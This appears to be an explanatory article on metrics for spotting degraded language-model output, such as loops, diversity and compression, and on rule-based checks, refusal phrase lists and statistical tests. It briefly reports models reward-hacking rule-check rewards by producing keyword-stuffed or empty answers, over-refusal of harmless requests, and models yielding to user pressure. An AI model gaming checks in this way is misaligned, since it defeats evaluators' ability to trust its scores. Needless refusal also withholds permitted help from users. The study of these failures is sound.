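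Tiny responses can also be correct. Five of the 20 prompts in that study are yes-or-no questions, and three ask the model to repeat a single word, such as "house". In a check with eight prompts, one kind of lesion produced three tiny responses in eight outputs (a rate of 0.375) under each of five random versions of the damage. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many tiny responses the undamaged model gives to the same prompts.

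### Share of alphabetic characters

The letter ratio is the number of letters divided by the number of characters, with or without spaces. It drops when a model writes strings of punctuation, which Roll and colleagues often saw after one type of lesion. It drops just as much when a model without a lesion switches to a table, a formula or computer code, as in the correct reply "7 × 12 = 84", which contains no letters.

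Counting letters does not detect nonsense made of letters. One of the damaged models answered a question about cutting tools by repeating the invented word "kneec" several times, and that word contains only letters. The score also depends on which characters count as letters. A rule that accepts only A to Z treats "é" as damage and gives a fluent answer in Chinese a score of zero.

### The unique-word ratio and its dependence on length

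The unique-word ratio is V / N, where V is the number of distinct words and N is the total number of words. Linguists call it the type-token ratio. It falls when a model repeats itself, but also when a model writes more.

Each word adds one to N, but it adds one to V only if the text hasn't already used it. Almost every word is new near the start, but the text soon uses up "the", "and" and much of its topic's vocabulary, so V grows more slowly than N. If the first 50 words of an answer contain 40 distinct words and the next 50 add 25 new ones, V/N falls from 0.80 to 0.65, even though the writing is no more repetitive than expected.

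A lesion that cuts answers short raises the ratio, which reaches its maximum of 1.00 for any one-word answer. This can reverse the comparison, making the damaged model appear to have a richer vocabulary than the intact one.

Michael Covington and Joe McFall proposed a repair in 2010, the *moving-average type-token ratio* (MATTR). A window of w words slides along the text one word at a time. The script computes the ratio inside each window and averages the results:

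MATTR = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k, with k = N − w + 1

Each r is the number of distinct words in one window divided by w. All windows are the same size, so a long text no longer scores lower just because it is long.

With a window of five words, the grass text has seven windows. The first, "the boy pushes the girl", has four distinct words and scores 0.80. The other six have no repeated words and score 1.00, so MATTR is 6.8 / 7, or 0.97. The doubled text has six windows, all of which score 0.80. If the model had written the sentence a hundred times, MATTR would still be 0.80, but the plain ratio would fall to 0.008.

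A short window removes the length effect but also misses the loop, because the repeated sentence is five words long and no five-word window contains more than one full copy. A ten-word window gives the doubled text a value of 0.40. The window has to be longer than the repetition to detect it, but no longer than the shortest text, and these requirements can conflict for short outputs.

Published MATTR values can only be interpreted if the window size is known. *Three Buddhist Vocabularies* (2026), a study of English translations of Buddhist scripture, uses a 500-word window and cites typical values of 0.70 to 0.80 for fiction and 0.50 to 0.60 for academic prose. These values can't be used to judge 80-token outputs, which are shorter than the window. *Automatic Identification of Alzheimer's Disease using Lexical Features extracted from Language Samples* (2023) uses two versions of MATTR, one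 of which sets the window to a tenth of the text. Longer texts then get longer windows, which brings back the dependence on length that MATTR was meant to remove.

The *measure of textual lexical diversity* (MTLD) instead counts how many words it takes for the ratio to fall to a fixed threshold. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which evaluates simulated patients with depression, uses a threshold of 0.72. Each time the ratio reaches the threshold, the script records the number of words and starts a new stretch. The score is the average length of these stretches over one forward and one backward pass. In the doubled text, the ratio first falls below 0.72 at the sixth word, but in the grass text it never does, so the script has to extrapolate from an incomplete stretch. This extrapolation makes MTLD unstable on short texts, so *PSI-Bench* applies it only to conversations with at least about 100 words from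 the patient.

The crudest way to make diversity scores comparable across texts of different lengths is to cut all texts to the same length. *SPA* (2026), which compares methods for rewriting training texts, drops every text under 100 words and cuts the rest to exactly 100 before measuring diversity. In a lesion study, however, this would discard the outputs that stopped early and could remove a loop that began after word 100.

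### Repeated-token mass

Roll and colleagues also count *repeated-token mass*, the share of tokens whose type occurs more than three times in the text. In the doubled text, "the" occurs four times, so the score is 4 / 10, or 0.4. In the grass text, "the" occurs only three times, so the score is 0. If the threshold were "more than twice", the grass text would score 3 / 11, or 0.27.

The feature is good at finding text dominated by a few words, and the collapsed text scores the maximum of 1.00. Length affects this feature too, but raises it. Any ordinary 200-word answer uses "the" more than three times, so with a fixed cut-off, the feature counts more normal word use as repetition as the text gets longer.

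Pooling several outputs before counting has the same effect. In the check with eight prompts, Roll and colleagues pooled the outputs, and the mass was 14% for one kind of lesion and 19% for another. In a larger check with 20 prompts, it was 38% and 37%. The larger check also had lesions at more points in the model, which may account for part of the rise. Even so, masses computed from eight pooled outputs, from 20, and from each output separately aren't comparable with one another. A cut-off that grows with the length of the text would reduce the problem.

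### Repeated phrases and loops

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The doubled text contains seven 4-grams, of which five are distinct, while all eight 4-grams in the grass text are distinct. *N-gram diversity* is the sum of the ratios of distinct to total n-grams for n from 1 to 4, so its maximum is 4. The grass text scores 3.82 and the doubled text 2.29.

Repetition of a longer n-gram is stronger evidence of a malfunction. People repeat "of the" all the time, but they seldom repeat 30 words exactly. Long n-grams are therefore well suited to detecting loops, in which a model writes the same passage again and again. Loops are common in some *reasoning models*, which reason at length in writing before they answer.

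Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, call a response a loop if any 30-gram appears in it at least 20 times. They gave problems from a school mathematics contest to nine open reasoning models and collected 20 responses per problem at each setting. They then varied the n-gram length and the minimum number of repeats. The table shows the share of responses that count as loops at temperature zero for four of the models.

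| Model | 30-gram, 20 times | 30-gram, 60 times | 10-gram, 20 times | 10-gram, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% | 80% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% | 47% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% | 59% | 84% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% | 16% | 49% |

QwQ-32B is counted as looping in 4% or 49% of its responses, depending on the rule used to detect loops. When Pipis and colleagues read responses that only the loosest rule had flagged, nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B loops more than OpenThinker3-1.5B under the standard rule but less under the other three. The researchers write that small changes to their standard rule don't change the order of the models, but requiring 60 repetitions instead of 20 swaps these two.

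The strict rule works well within its intended range. A normal solution to a mathematics problem would rarely repeat the same 30 words 20 times, and the results follow sensible patterns. Loops became rarer at higher temperatures, and larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of those to easy ones. Reading the extra flags showed that the strict rule had missed few word-for-word loops.

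The rule can miss loops in short outputs. A model has to repeat a five-word sentence 25 times, or 125 words, before the same 30-gram appears 20 times. An 80-word output that only repeats "The boy pushes the girl" contains the same 30-gram just 11 times, so the rule doesn't flag it. Pipis and colleagues halved the required number to ten for models that write shorter responses. A study of very short outputs would also need a much shorter n-gram and a new check for false alarms.

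Other researchers tie the cut-off to the task or to how the response ends. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a set of 700 arithmetic and logic problems that tend to cause loops. They count a repeated string of digits as a loop once it exceeds 500 tokens, because no problem in the set asks for more than 500 digits. A lower limit could penalise a correct answer, such as the repeating decimals of 1/7. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts a response as a loop only if its wording recurs and it reaches the output limit. This excludes a repeated equation followed by a normal ending but includes a loop with small changes of wording. The output-limit condition helps only if normal answers end well before the limit.

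On LoopBench, the share of responses with a loop ranged from about 5% (Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning on) to 62% (a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1). The LoopBench problems were chosen to induce loops. On ordinary contest mathematics, the same two models looped in 0% and 7% of responses. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier.

Counts of exactly repeated n-grams detect a loop late, because they mostly miss the early phase in which the model repeats itself in different words. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by the model's internal activity while writing them and found that the model was already cycling through the same groups before it began to repeat itself word for word. In that early phase, the sentences differ in wording but add nothing new. Pipis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model explained repeatedly, in varying words, that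 the letters of a pair go in alphabetical order, and later settled on one sentence and repeated it.

A model that loops has not necessarily failed at the task. Two Phi-4 reasoning models often solved the problem, presented the answer, and then got stuck repeating that they would give it in plain text. They looped more on easy problems than on hard ones because they reached the answer more often on the easy ones.

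Loops also depend on the generation settings. Pipis and colleagues found that raising the temperature removed most of them, although the smaller OpenThinker models still wrote longer responses than the model they had learned from. For one type of lesion, Roll and colleagues found that the repetition symptom disappeared at temperature 0.7 with a *repetition penalty*, which makes the model less likely to reuse words. Repetition counts from two conditions are therefore comparable only if both used the same settings.

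All these rules are applied to one output at a time, so they miss the repetition when a model gives the same polite refusal to every prompt. *Self-repetition* measures repetition across outputs. For each 4-gram in an output, the script counts how many other outputs contain it. It then adds up the counts, adds 1, and takes the logarithm. An output that shares no 4-gram with the others scores zero. Longer outputs have more 4-grams to share, so this score also rises with length.

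### Compression ratio

File compression offers a way to measure repetition without choosing n. The program gzip replaces a string that it has already seen with a short pointer to the earlier copy, and gives frequent symbols shorter codes. The more often a text repeats itself, the smaller the compressed file. The compression ratio is usually

size of the original / size of the compressed file

so a higher value means more repetition. But some researchers turn the fraction upside down. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports 0.541 for human text and 0.587 for machine text, where *lower* means more repetition. In the more usual form, these are 1.85 and 1.70. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) even describes the ratio one way in its prose and the other way in its formula, so it is safest to check which file size is on top.

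Compression doesn't work well on single short outputs. Gzip adds about 18 bytes to every file, and a 50-character text usually gets larger when compressed. Researchers therefore tend to join all the outputs of a condition into one file, so the compression ratio also reflects repetition between outputs. Gzip only detects repeats within about 32,000 characters of each other, so the order of the outputs can affect the result.

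*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* applied the ratio and several other measures to 500 news articles and to summaries of them written by people and six models, all from 2023 or earlier. The table shows some of the results.

| Text | Average words | Compression ratio | Ratio for word classes | MATTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full articles | 452 | 2.62 | 5.54 | 0.837 |
| Their first three sentences | 76 | 2.37 | 5.50 | 0.856 |
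| Human summaries | 52 | 2.28 | 5.33 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4 summaries | 55 | 2.36 | 5.46 | 0.853 |
| StableLM summaries | 133 | 2.72 | 5.94 | 0.792 |

The first two rows use the same articles by the same journalists. Cutting the articles down lowered the compression ratio by 0.25, about three times the difference between GPT-4's summaries and the human ones. MATTR changed much less. Length can't explain StableLM's result, because its summaries are shorter than the full articles and still compress better. Since shortening a text tends to lower its compression ratio, a higher ratio in the shorter text is stronger evidence that it is more repetitive.

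For the word-class column, each word is replaced with its part of speech before the text is compressed. "The boy pushes the girl" and "The dog chases the cat" then become the same sequence: determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) uses this method to find models that reuse sentence patterns with new words. A separate tagging program assigns the labels, and it makes mistakes, probably more of them on garbled text. Researchers also have to keep using the same version of the program to get the same values later.

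Compressibility is also different from predictability. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, the machine text was 8.5% less compressible than the human text, yet it was easier for the language model GPT-2 to predict. Gzip only exploits strings that recur in the file. A language model has also learned which words usually follow others, so it can predict a text well even if no phrase repeats.

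### Entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its use over its words. If pᵢ is the share of the text that word i takes up, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_V log₂ p_V)

H is measured in bits. It is zero when a single word makes up the whole text and reaches its maximum, log₂ V, when all V words are equally frequent. In the doubled text, "the" makes up 40% of the words and three other words make up 20% each, so H is 1.92 bits, compared with 3.03 bits for the grass text.

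The doubled text scores lower because it uses fewer different words. Repeating a whole text doesn't change its entropy, because each word's share stays the same. One copy of "The boy pushes the girl" has 1.92 bits, and so do a hundred copies. Entropy detects when a model falls back on a few words, but it can miss a loop if the repeated passage uses many different words. Compression would easily detect that loop.

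Longer texts use more distinct words, which raises the maximum possible H, so researchers often divide H by that maximum, log₂ V. But this removes vocabulary size from the measure, and with it most of the difference between the two texts' scores. The doubled text now scores 0.96 and the grass text 0.95, because the doubled text's four words are spread slightly more evenly than the grass text's nine.

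Bajemon and Rochet's script uses this normalised form, with a small bonus for vocabulary, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one of their two worked examples, a technical paragraph has 43 distinct words left after the script removes the common ones, and it scores 100. In the other, a repetitive advertisement with only 13 left scores 95.2. On a collection of 500 web sources, 84% scored exactly 100, so the feature can hardly distinguish one ordinary text from another. Adding a block of repeated keywords still lowered the score by 7.4 points on average.

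Papers on loops also use "entropy" to mean the model's uncertainty about its next token. Duan and colleagues report that this entropy falls almost to zero when a loop begins. Measuring it requires the model's internal probabilities, so it isn't a surface feature.

### Features that duplicate each other or never change

Many of these measures respond to the same repetition, so if the unique-word ratio, n-gram diversity and compression ratio all shift together, that is closer to one finding than to three. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found that the compression ratio correlates moderately to strongly with most of the other scores. It recommends reporting the compression ratio, self-repetition and Self-BLEU, which measures how many phrases each output shares with the others, and always giving the length.

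Bajemon and Rochet report an extreme case of overlapping features in their own score, which combines eleven features to rate web pages. They intended it as a filter that needs little computation, for finding material that AI search engines might cite. One feature is the entropy measure, and another, called "information density", consists of 70% entropy, 20% vocabulary measures and 10% word sophistication. The two features correlate at 0.94. Across both features, entropy makes up about 42% of the score's total weight. When the researchers set the entropy feature's weight to zero and refitted the others, the score performed almost as well as before. The duplication did little harm to the total score, but anyone who treated the eleven features as separate pieces of evidence would have counted entropy twice.

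The same problem arises when researchers treat a feature profile as a point in space and measure how far it moves. If entropy shifts by one unit and a near-copy of it does the same, the distance is about 1.4 instead of 1, and a second near-copy raises it to about 1.7. The distance therefore depends partly on how many versions of the same measure the researchers included.

Three other features in the score describe how a page is organised. They return a constant 20 unless the page has at least two substantial blocks of text or two sections with headings. Most of the sources in the test collection were plain passages, so all three features were 20 for most of them. A feature that never varies adds nothing to a comparison and can't be standardised, because its standard deviation is zero. These features can also mislead, because all three may jump at once if a new prompt leads a model to write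 headings, even though only the formatting has changed.

Faults in a feature are easy to find by plotting its values, computing its correlations with other features, and making edits with a known effect. When Bajemon and Rochet added quotations to French pages, the feature meant to reward quotable sentences fell by 1.9 points because its patterns recognised definitions but not quoted speech. After they added the missing patterns, the same edit raised it by 43.7 points. They later found that their keyword test had been putting a space between all the letters, so for some time they had been adding single letters to the pages instead of keywords.

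## Features that compare the output with the prompt or with a rule

A fluent answer to the wrong question can have normal length, word variety and entropy. A script can detect the problem only if it also uses the prompt. It can measure how much of the prompt's wording reappears in the output, or check the output against a requirement such as a word limit.

### Prompt recall and copying

*Prompt-content recall* is the share of the prompt's content words that reappear in the output. Content words are all words except function words such as "the", "is" and "in".

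recall = distinct content words of the prompt that occur in the output / distinct content words of the prompt

*Prompt-bigram copy rate* is the share of the output's word pairs, or bigrams, that come from the prompt.

copy rate = word pairs in the output that also occur in the prompt / all word pairs in the output

Scores such as BLEU apply a similar idea to a reference answer instead of the prompt.

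One prompt that Roll and colleagues use asks the model to describe the scene "The boy is pushing the girl." Suppose a model answers, "The boy is pushing the girl, and she looks upset." For simplicity, we treat only the scene sentence as the prompt. Its content words are "boy", "pushing" and "girl", and all three reappear in the answer, so recall is 3/3, or 1.00. The answer has ten words and so nine word pairs. Five of these pairs, from "the boy" to "the girl", also occur in the prompt, so the copy rate is 5/9, or 0.56.

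| Task | Output | Recall | Copy rate | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the sentence | The boy is pushing the girl. | 1.00 | 1.00 | Correct |
| Describe the scene | The boy is pushing the girl. (five times) | 1.00 | 0.86 | Failure |
| Describe the scene | The girl is pushing the boy. | 1.00 | 0.80 | Wrong |
| Describe the scene | The boy is pushing the girl, and she looks upset. | 1.00 | 0.56 | Good |
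| Describe the scene | One child shoves another, who looks upset. | 0 | 0 | Good |

The fivefold repetition comes from one of Roll and colleagues' damaged models, and the other outputs are invented. Copying the sentence is correct if the task is to repeat it but wrong if the task is to describe the scene. The paraphrase scores zero on both features, even though it describes the scene well.

Averaging over different tasks can therefore hide damage. If a lesion makes a model stop copying when it should repeat and start copying when it should describe, the two changes may cancel out in the average. Calculating both features separately for each type of task avoids this.

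Recall also tends to rise with length, because a longer output has more chances to mention each word. In an undamaged model's answer to the same prompt, the first three sentences mention the girl but not the boy or the pushing, so their recall is 0.33. The answer then refers to "the boy's actions – pushing", which raises recall to 1.00 if the script treats "boy's" as "boy". A lesion that stops answers early would lower recall even if the model stayed on topic.

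Recall also depends on which parts of the prompt the script counts. If it includes the instruction to describe what is happening in the following scene, the prompt has seven content words instead of three. The answer about the upset girl then has a recall of only 0.43, because a good description doesn't need to contain "describe" or "following". When the task is to repeat one word, the correct answer contains no word pairs, so a script that measures copying by shared word pairs may score a perfect repetition as zero copying.

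### Exact match and the first "yes" or "no"

A rule check returns only pass or fail. The strictest kind is *exact match*, which compares the output with one correct string, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), a study of lesions in 11 models, uses three such rules to score 15 short questions from the TAB.

To pass a repetition item, the output must match the target exactly after the script converts it to lower case and strips quotation marks and final punctuation. The two Llama-2 chat models failed all five repetition items even before they were damaged. Asked to repeat "breakfast", the larger one wrote, "Sure! Breakfast." It could repeat the word, but the added "Sure!" made the output fail the exact match.

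This also makes the rule useless for detecting damage in those models. The study measures damage as the number of items the intact model gets right minus the number the lesioned model gets right. A model that starts at zero on repetition cannot score any lower. A lesion could even appear to improve it by removing the "Sure!" and leaving the rest.

A more lenient rule could accept any output that contains the target. It would pass "Sure! Breakfast.", but also an output that repeats "breakfast" until it reaches the output limit. Reporting the results of both rules, along with output length, would separate these cases.

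For yes-or-no questions, the script takes the first "yes" or "no" in the output as the answer, so it counts "No doubt about it, yes" as "no". Guessing is a bigger problem, because the correct answer is "yes" for three of the five yes-or-no questions that Roll and colleagues use, and a model that can only write "yes" therefore scores 60%.

Each word-comprehension question gives six options and asks, for example, which one is an animal with a mane. The script treats the first option named in the output as the answer. Because the correct option always comes first in the prompt, a damaged model that just copies the list would get every item right. Shuffling the options would fix this, and a high copy rate would reveal the copying.

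Even a minimum-length rule can fail on damaged text if it counts invisible characters. The study excludes story and recipe answers shorter than 20 characters. Some lesions made the larger Llama-2 model write a few letters followed by a long run of invisible characters, which the script does not count. If it did, the answer "tOoOO", followed by 170 of them, would have passed.

### Word limits and required formats

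*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which made rule checks a standard way to test whether models follow instructions. Its 541 prompts are built from 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as using a given keyword three times, staying under a word limit, avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase.

IFEval reports the share of individual instructions that a model follows and the share of prompts on which it follows all of them. The second figure is lower. For example, if a model has an independent 90% chance of following each of three instructions, it has a 73% chance of following all three.

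Each figure also has a strict and a loose version. If the prompt requires the ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts it in bold, the strict check fails because the asterisks that mark bold text break the match. The loose check also tests the output with such marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed, and passes it if any version passes. An answer with an added introductory line can therefore pass, although "Sure! Breakfast." would still fail because it is all on one line. The loose check can also pass an answer that is over the word limit, because deleting a line makes it shorter. The 2023 version of GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under the strict check and 79.3% under the loose one.

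None of these checks measures whether the answer is correct. For example, one IFEval prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with instructions to use fewer than 487 words and label the name, location and year. A reply that names the wrong builder can still meet the word limit.

By 2025, many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) attributed this largely to overfitting on IFEval's 25 instruction types. They built a successor, IFBench, with 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, scored below 50% on it.

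Pyatkin and colleagues also used rule checks as the only reward in training, which can produce a model that passes the checks but answers poorly. One prompt asked how a flower shop should set its prices and required certain keywords, including "interview" five times. An overtrained model repeated the keywords in bold and gave no solution. In another experiment, training raised an eight-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares whole answers, from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding a reward for general quality made both changes smaller, with scores of 86.1 on IFEval and 31.6 on AlpacaEval.

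Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (*LIFT*, 2026) found the same problem in October 2026 when they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the training set that accompanies IFBench. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum, while the median answer length on a separate set of prompts had fallen from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words, and some training outputs consisted of empty section headings or one phrase repeated many times. A word count would have revealed the problem even though the pass rate improved steadily.

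Newer benchmarks therefore tend to add a check on content. Goldstein and colleagues built LIFT-Bench, in which a model writes a document with an outline and requirements for each section. For example, a script checks that a section uses "tournament" at least three times, and an LLM judge decides whether it covers the required history. Using a judge makes reliability a problem again. Its F1 score against human labels, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.73 out of 1.

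*Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes an IFEval-style test in which an answer scores zero if it is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit instructions it follows. A script can check for repetition and identify the language, but detecting incoherence usually requires a reader or an LLM judge.

### The ChatGPT drift study

The best-known dispute over a format rule dates from 2023 and concerns models that have since been replaced. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. They gave each version 50 easy programming problems from the website LeetCode and submitted the unedited replies to the site's automatic tests. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52% to 10%. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models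 Can Get Worse over Time*, some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was becoming stupider.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, AI as Normal Technology's reply to the first version of the study, objected that this test did not check whether the code was correct. The June models had begun to put three backticks before and after the code, which display it neatly in a chat window but make it invalid as a program. In the revised study, Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code and ran the tests again.

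| Version | Passed as written | Passed after removing other text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

GPT-4's apparent collapse disappears in the second column, where its score rises from 52% to 70%. The rise is only nine problems out of 50, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 had become better at programming, but nothing in that column suggests it had become worse.

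The original rule was still useful because it detected added marks that broke the prompt's instruction to return only code. Any software that ran those replies directly would have stopped working. But it was a mistake to interpret this formatting failure as a loss of programming ability.

Other results in the study also depend on formatting. When Chen and colleagues asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4's compliance fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June because the June version capitalised the word inside the brackets. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, the March version had the formatting problem. It sometimes found the answer, but the surrounding software couldn't read its replies, which helps explain why the share of correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June.

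The reply also criticised a test of whether models could identify prime numbers. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. AI as Normal Technology tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On this account, the model's default guess had changed but its ability had not.

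The revised study used 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. The two results probably differ because AI as Normal Technology excluded composites with any factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. Most composites in their range are divisible by a small number such as 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could apparently recognise these as composite. Reply length alone would have shown a change, since GPT-4's average reply to these questions shrank from 638 characters to four. The June version had stopped writing out its reasoning and just gave an answer.

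### Phrase lists that detect refusals

Researchers can measure how often a model declines requests by searching its outputs for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I can't" and "As an AI". Lists of these phrases are common in research on *over-refusal*, where a model declines a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, because it resembles a harmful one.

A change in wording can change how many outputs match a phrase list even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model refuses 20% of requests both before and after an update, but the list matches 90% of the old refusals and only 60% of the new ones. If the list matches no other responses, the measured refusal rate drops from 18% to 12%.

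Chen and colleagues considered it too difficult to detect refusals automatically, so they labelled every reply to 100 sensitive questions by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of the questions directly in March and 5% in June. Its refusals also changed from a paragraph of explanation to a single sentence of apology.

They also asked GPT-4 these questions with an instruction not to use "sorry" or "as an AI model". The March version avoided both phrases in 74% of its replies, and the June version in 19%. A list of those two phrases would have flagged 26% of the March replies and 81% of the June replies as refusals, a rise of 55 percentage points instead of 16. The comparison is rough because the instruction might have changed how willing the model was to answer. But unless it made the March version far more willing, the list would have missed refusals in about half of that version's replies.

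A check for refusal phrases can just as easily flag replies that don't refuse. Parikh tested models in conversations in which a user mentions a dying parent and then asks for a cheerful email. A considerate reply might well start with "I'm so sorry" and then provide the email. In the same set of conversations, Google's models tended to apologise when they gave in to pressure from the user.

A phrase list also needs a rule for conflicts and a default for outputs that match nothing. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* asks most models whether they know the story of Cinderella before asking them to tell it, and sorts the replies by their opening words. "I do" means yes, and "sorry" or "unfortunately" means no. "I do not" also begins with "I do", so the longer match takes precedence. A reply that matches neither list counts as a yes, even if it is gibberish.

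Comparing the list with human labels shows how large these errors are. Parikh compared a human coder's labels with those of LLM coders, which label the conversations from written definitions. Cohen's kappa was between 0.80 and 0.87 for most of the behaviours behind the main findings, but only 0.54 for *self-citation*. In self-citation, a model appeals to its own nature or rules, often with a stock phrase such as "as an AI", yet agreement was still low. A fixed phrase list needs its own comparison with human labels and, like a calibrated judge, needs labelled samples from every condition.

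### When a rule check measures meaning

A rule check can measure meaning when the task has only one correct output string. If the prompt asks for the product of 7 and 12 as digits and nothing else, only "84" is correct. The researcher does the interpretation in advance, when writing the question and working out the answer.

Parikh uses the same approach to measure agreement with the user. The test has 20 choices with no right answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. It presents each choice as a neutral question and as a statement that ends with "right?", and the model may reply only "yes" or "no". The test uses each option in turn as the one the user seems to prefer. The score is the rate of agreement with the statements minus the rate for the neutral questions, so a model that always writes "yes" scores zero. Across 45 models, scores ranged from −32 to +32 percentage points.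 Exact match works here because a "yes" is agreement, whatever the reason for it.

Programming tests apply the same idea to tasks with many correct answers. LeetCode's tests run the code and check its results, so two programs that share almost no lines can both pass. After Chen and colleagues removed the added marks, the tests measured whether the code solved the problem.

In a lesion study, scoring the undamaged model first is a simple way to check the rule. If the rule rejects answers that a reader would mark as correct, as it did for the Llama-2 models on repetition, the rule or the prompt needs fixing before the comparison begins. Scoring a few artificial outputs can also help, such as "yes" every time, a copy of the prompt, or an empty string. If one of these passes an item, passing that item doesn't show that the model understood the question.

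## Testing whether a set of features has changed

Comparing ten features gives ten chances to find a difference, and some features will differ between any two batches of text. For a single answer, researchers can combine the features into one distance between the batches, then estimate how often a distance at least that large would occur if nothing had changed.

### From several features to one distance

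Suppose a company rewrites the instructions that precede every conversation and tries the old and new versions on four models, using the same test questions and settings. A script computes three features for every output and averages them for each of the eight combinations of model and version. The numbers here are invented.

| | Words | Unique-word ratio | Tiny responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, old → new | 58 → 52 | 0.78 → 0.76 | 2% → 6% |
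| Model B, old → new | 56 → 50 | 0.72 → 0.66 | 16% → 18% |
| Model C, old → new | 50 → 46 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 10% → 12% |
| Model D, old → new | 46 → 42 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 10% → 6% |
| Mean change | −5 | −0.03 | +1 point |
| Standard deviation of the eight averages | 5 | 0.05 | 5 points |
| Mean change in standard deviations | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

Each model serves as its own comparison, so it doesn't matter that model D writes shorter answers than model A under either version.

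The raw changes have different units, and a drop of 5 words would swamp a drop of 0.03 in a ratio. *Z-scoring* puts the features on one scale. For each feature, the script subtracts the average of all eight conditions and divides by their standard deviation. The subtracted average cancels when we compare old with new, which leaves the last row of the table. That row is the mean difference vector, and its Euclidean length is the distance between the two feature profiles:

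√(1.0² + 0.6² + 0.2²) = √1.40 ≈ 1.18

Z-scoring makes the result depend on how much the conditions already vary. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models write several kinds of text with and without a strong appeal to do well. The appeal made reports on technical incidents 66 words longer and essays only 17 words longer, but the effects were similar in standard deviations (0.58 and 0.46). Distances from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same scale.

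### The distance when nothing has changed

A distance of 1.18 means little by itself, because a distance can't be negative and random differences alone raise it above zero. Those differences push some features up and others down, but they don't cancel out because each one is squared before being added to the total. Adding features usually makes the distance larger, even if the new features contain only noise.

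A *sign-flip test* estimates how large the distance would be by chance. If the new instructions had no effect, the labels "old" and "new" would be arbitrary within each model. Swapping the labels for one model reverses the sign of all its differences. With four models there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to assign the labels, and we compute the distance for each. In this example, the 16 distances range from 0.40 to 1.18, with an average of 0.65.

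The real labels give the largest distance, and so does swapping the labels in all four pairs, since that only reverses the direction of the vector. The p-value is the share of the 16 assignments with a distance at least as large as the real one, which is 2/16, or 0.125. This is the smallest p-value that four pairs can produce, so no result could pass the usual threshold of 0.05. With six pairs a result could pass, since the smallest p-value would be 2/64, or about 0.03.

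Without natural pairs, researchers can use a *permutation test*. They pool the outputs from both conditions, split the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute the distance. They repeat this at least a thousand times, and the p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the original. The test is valid if the samples are exchangeable when nothing has changed, meaning that any reordering is equally likely (*Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2024). Outputs from different models are not exchangeable, so a study that covers several models should shuffle the condition labels only within each model.

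A *bootstrap interval* describes how uncertain the distance is. The script draws four models from the original four with replacement and recomputes the distance. One draw might contain A, A, C and D, which gives a distance of 1.12. The script repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. An interval that excludes zero is evidence of a change for a single feature but not for a distance, because random noise alone would keep almost every resampled distance above zero.

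### The unit of analysis

If each of the four models answered 5,000 questions, the study would have 40,000 outputs but only four pairs of models. The extra outputs make each average more precise, but they don't show how a fifth model would respond to the new instructions, because outputs from one model share that model's tendencies. Treating all 40,000 as independent cases would make almost any difference statistically significant.

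The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. If the claim is about language models in general, the independent cases are the models, or even the model families, since models from one developer often share training data and design. If the claim is that one particular model has changed, each request can count as a case, but the result then applies only to the prompts in the test.

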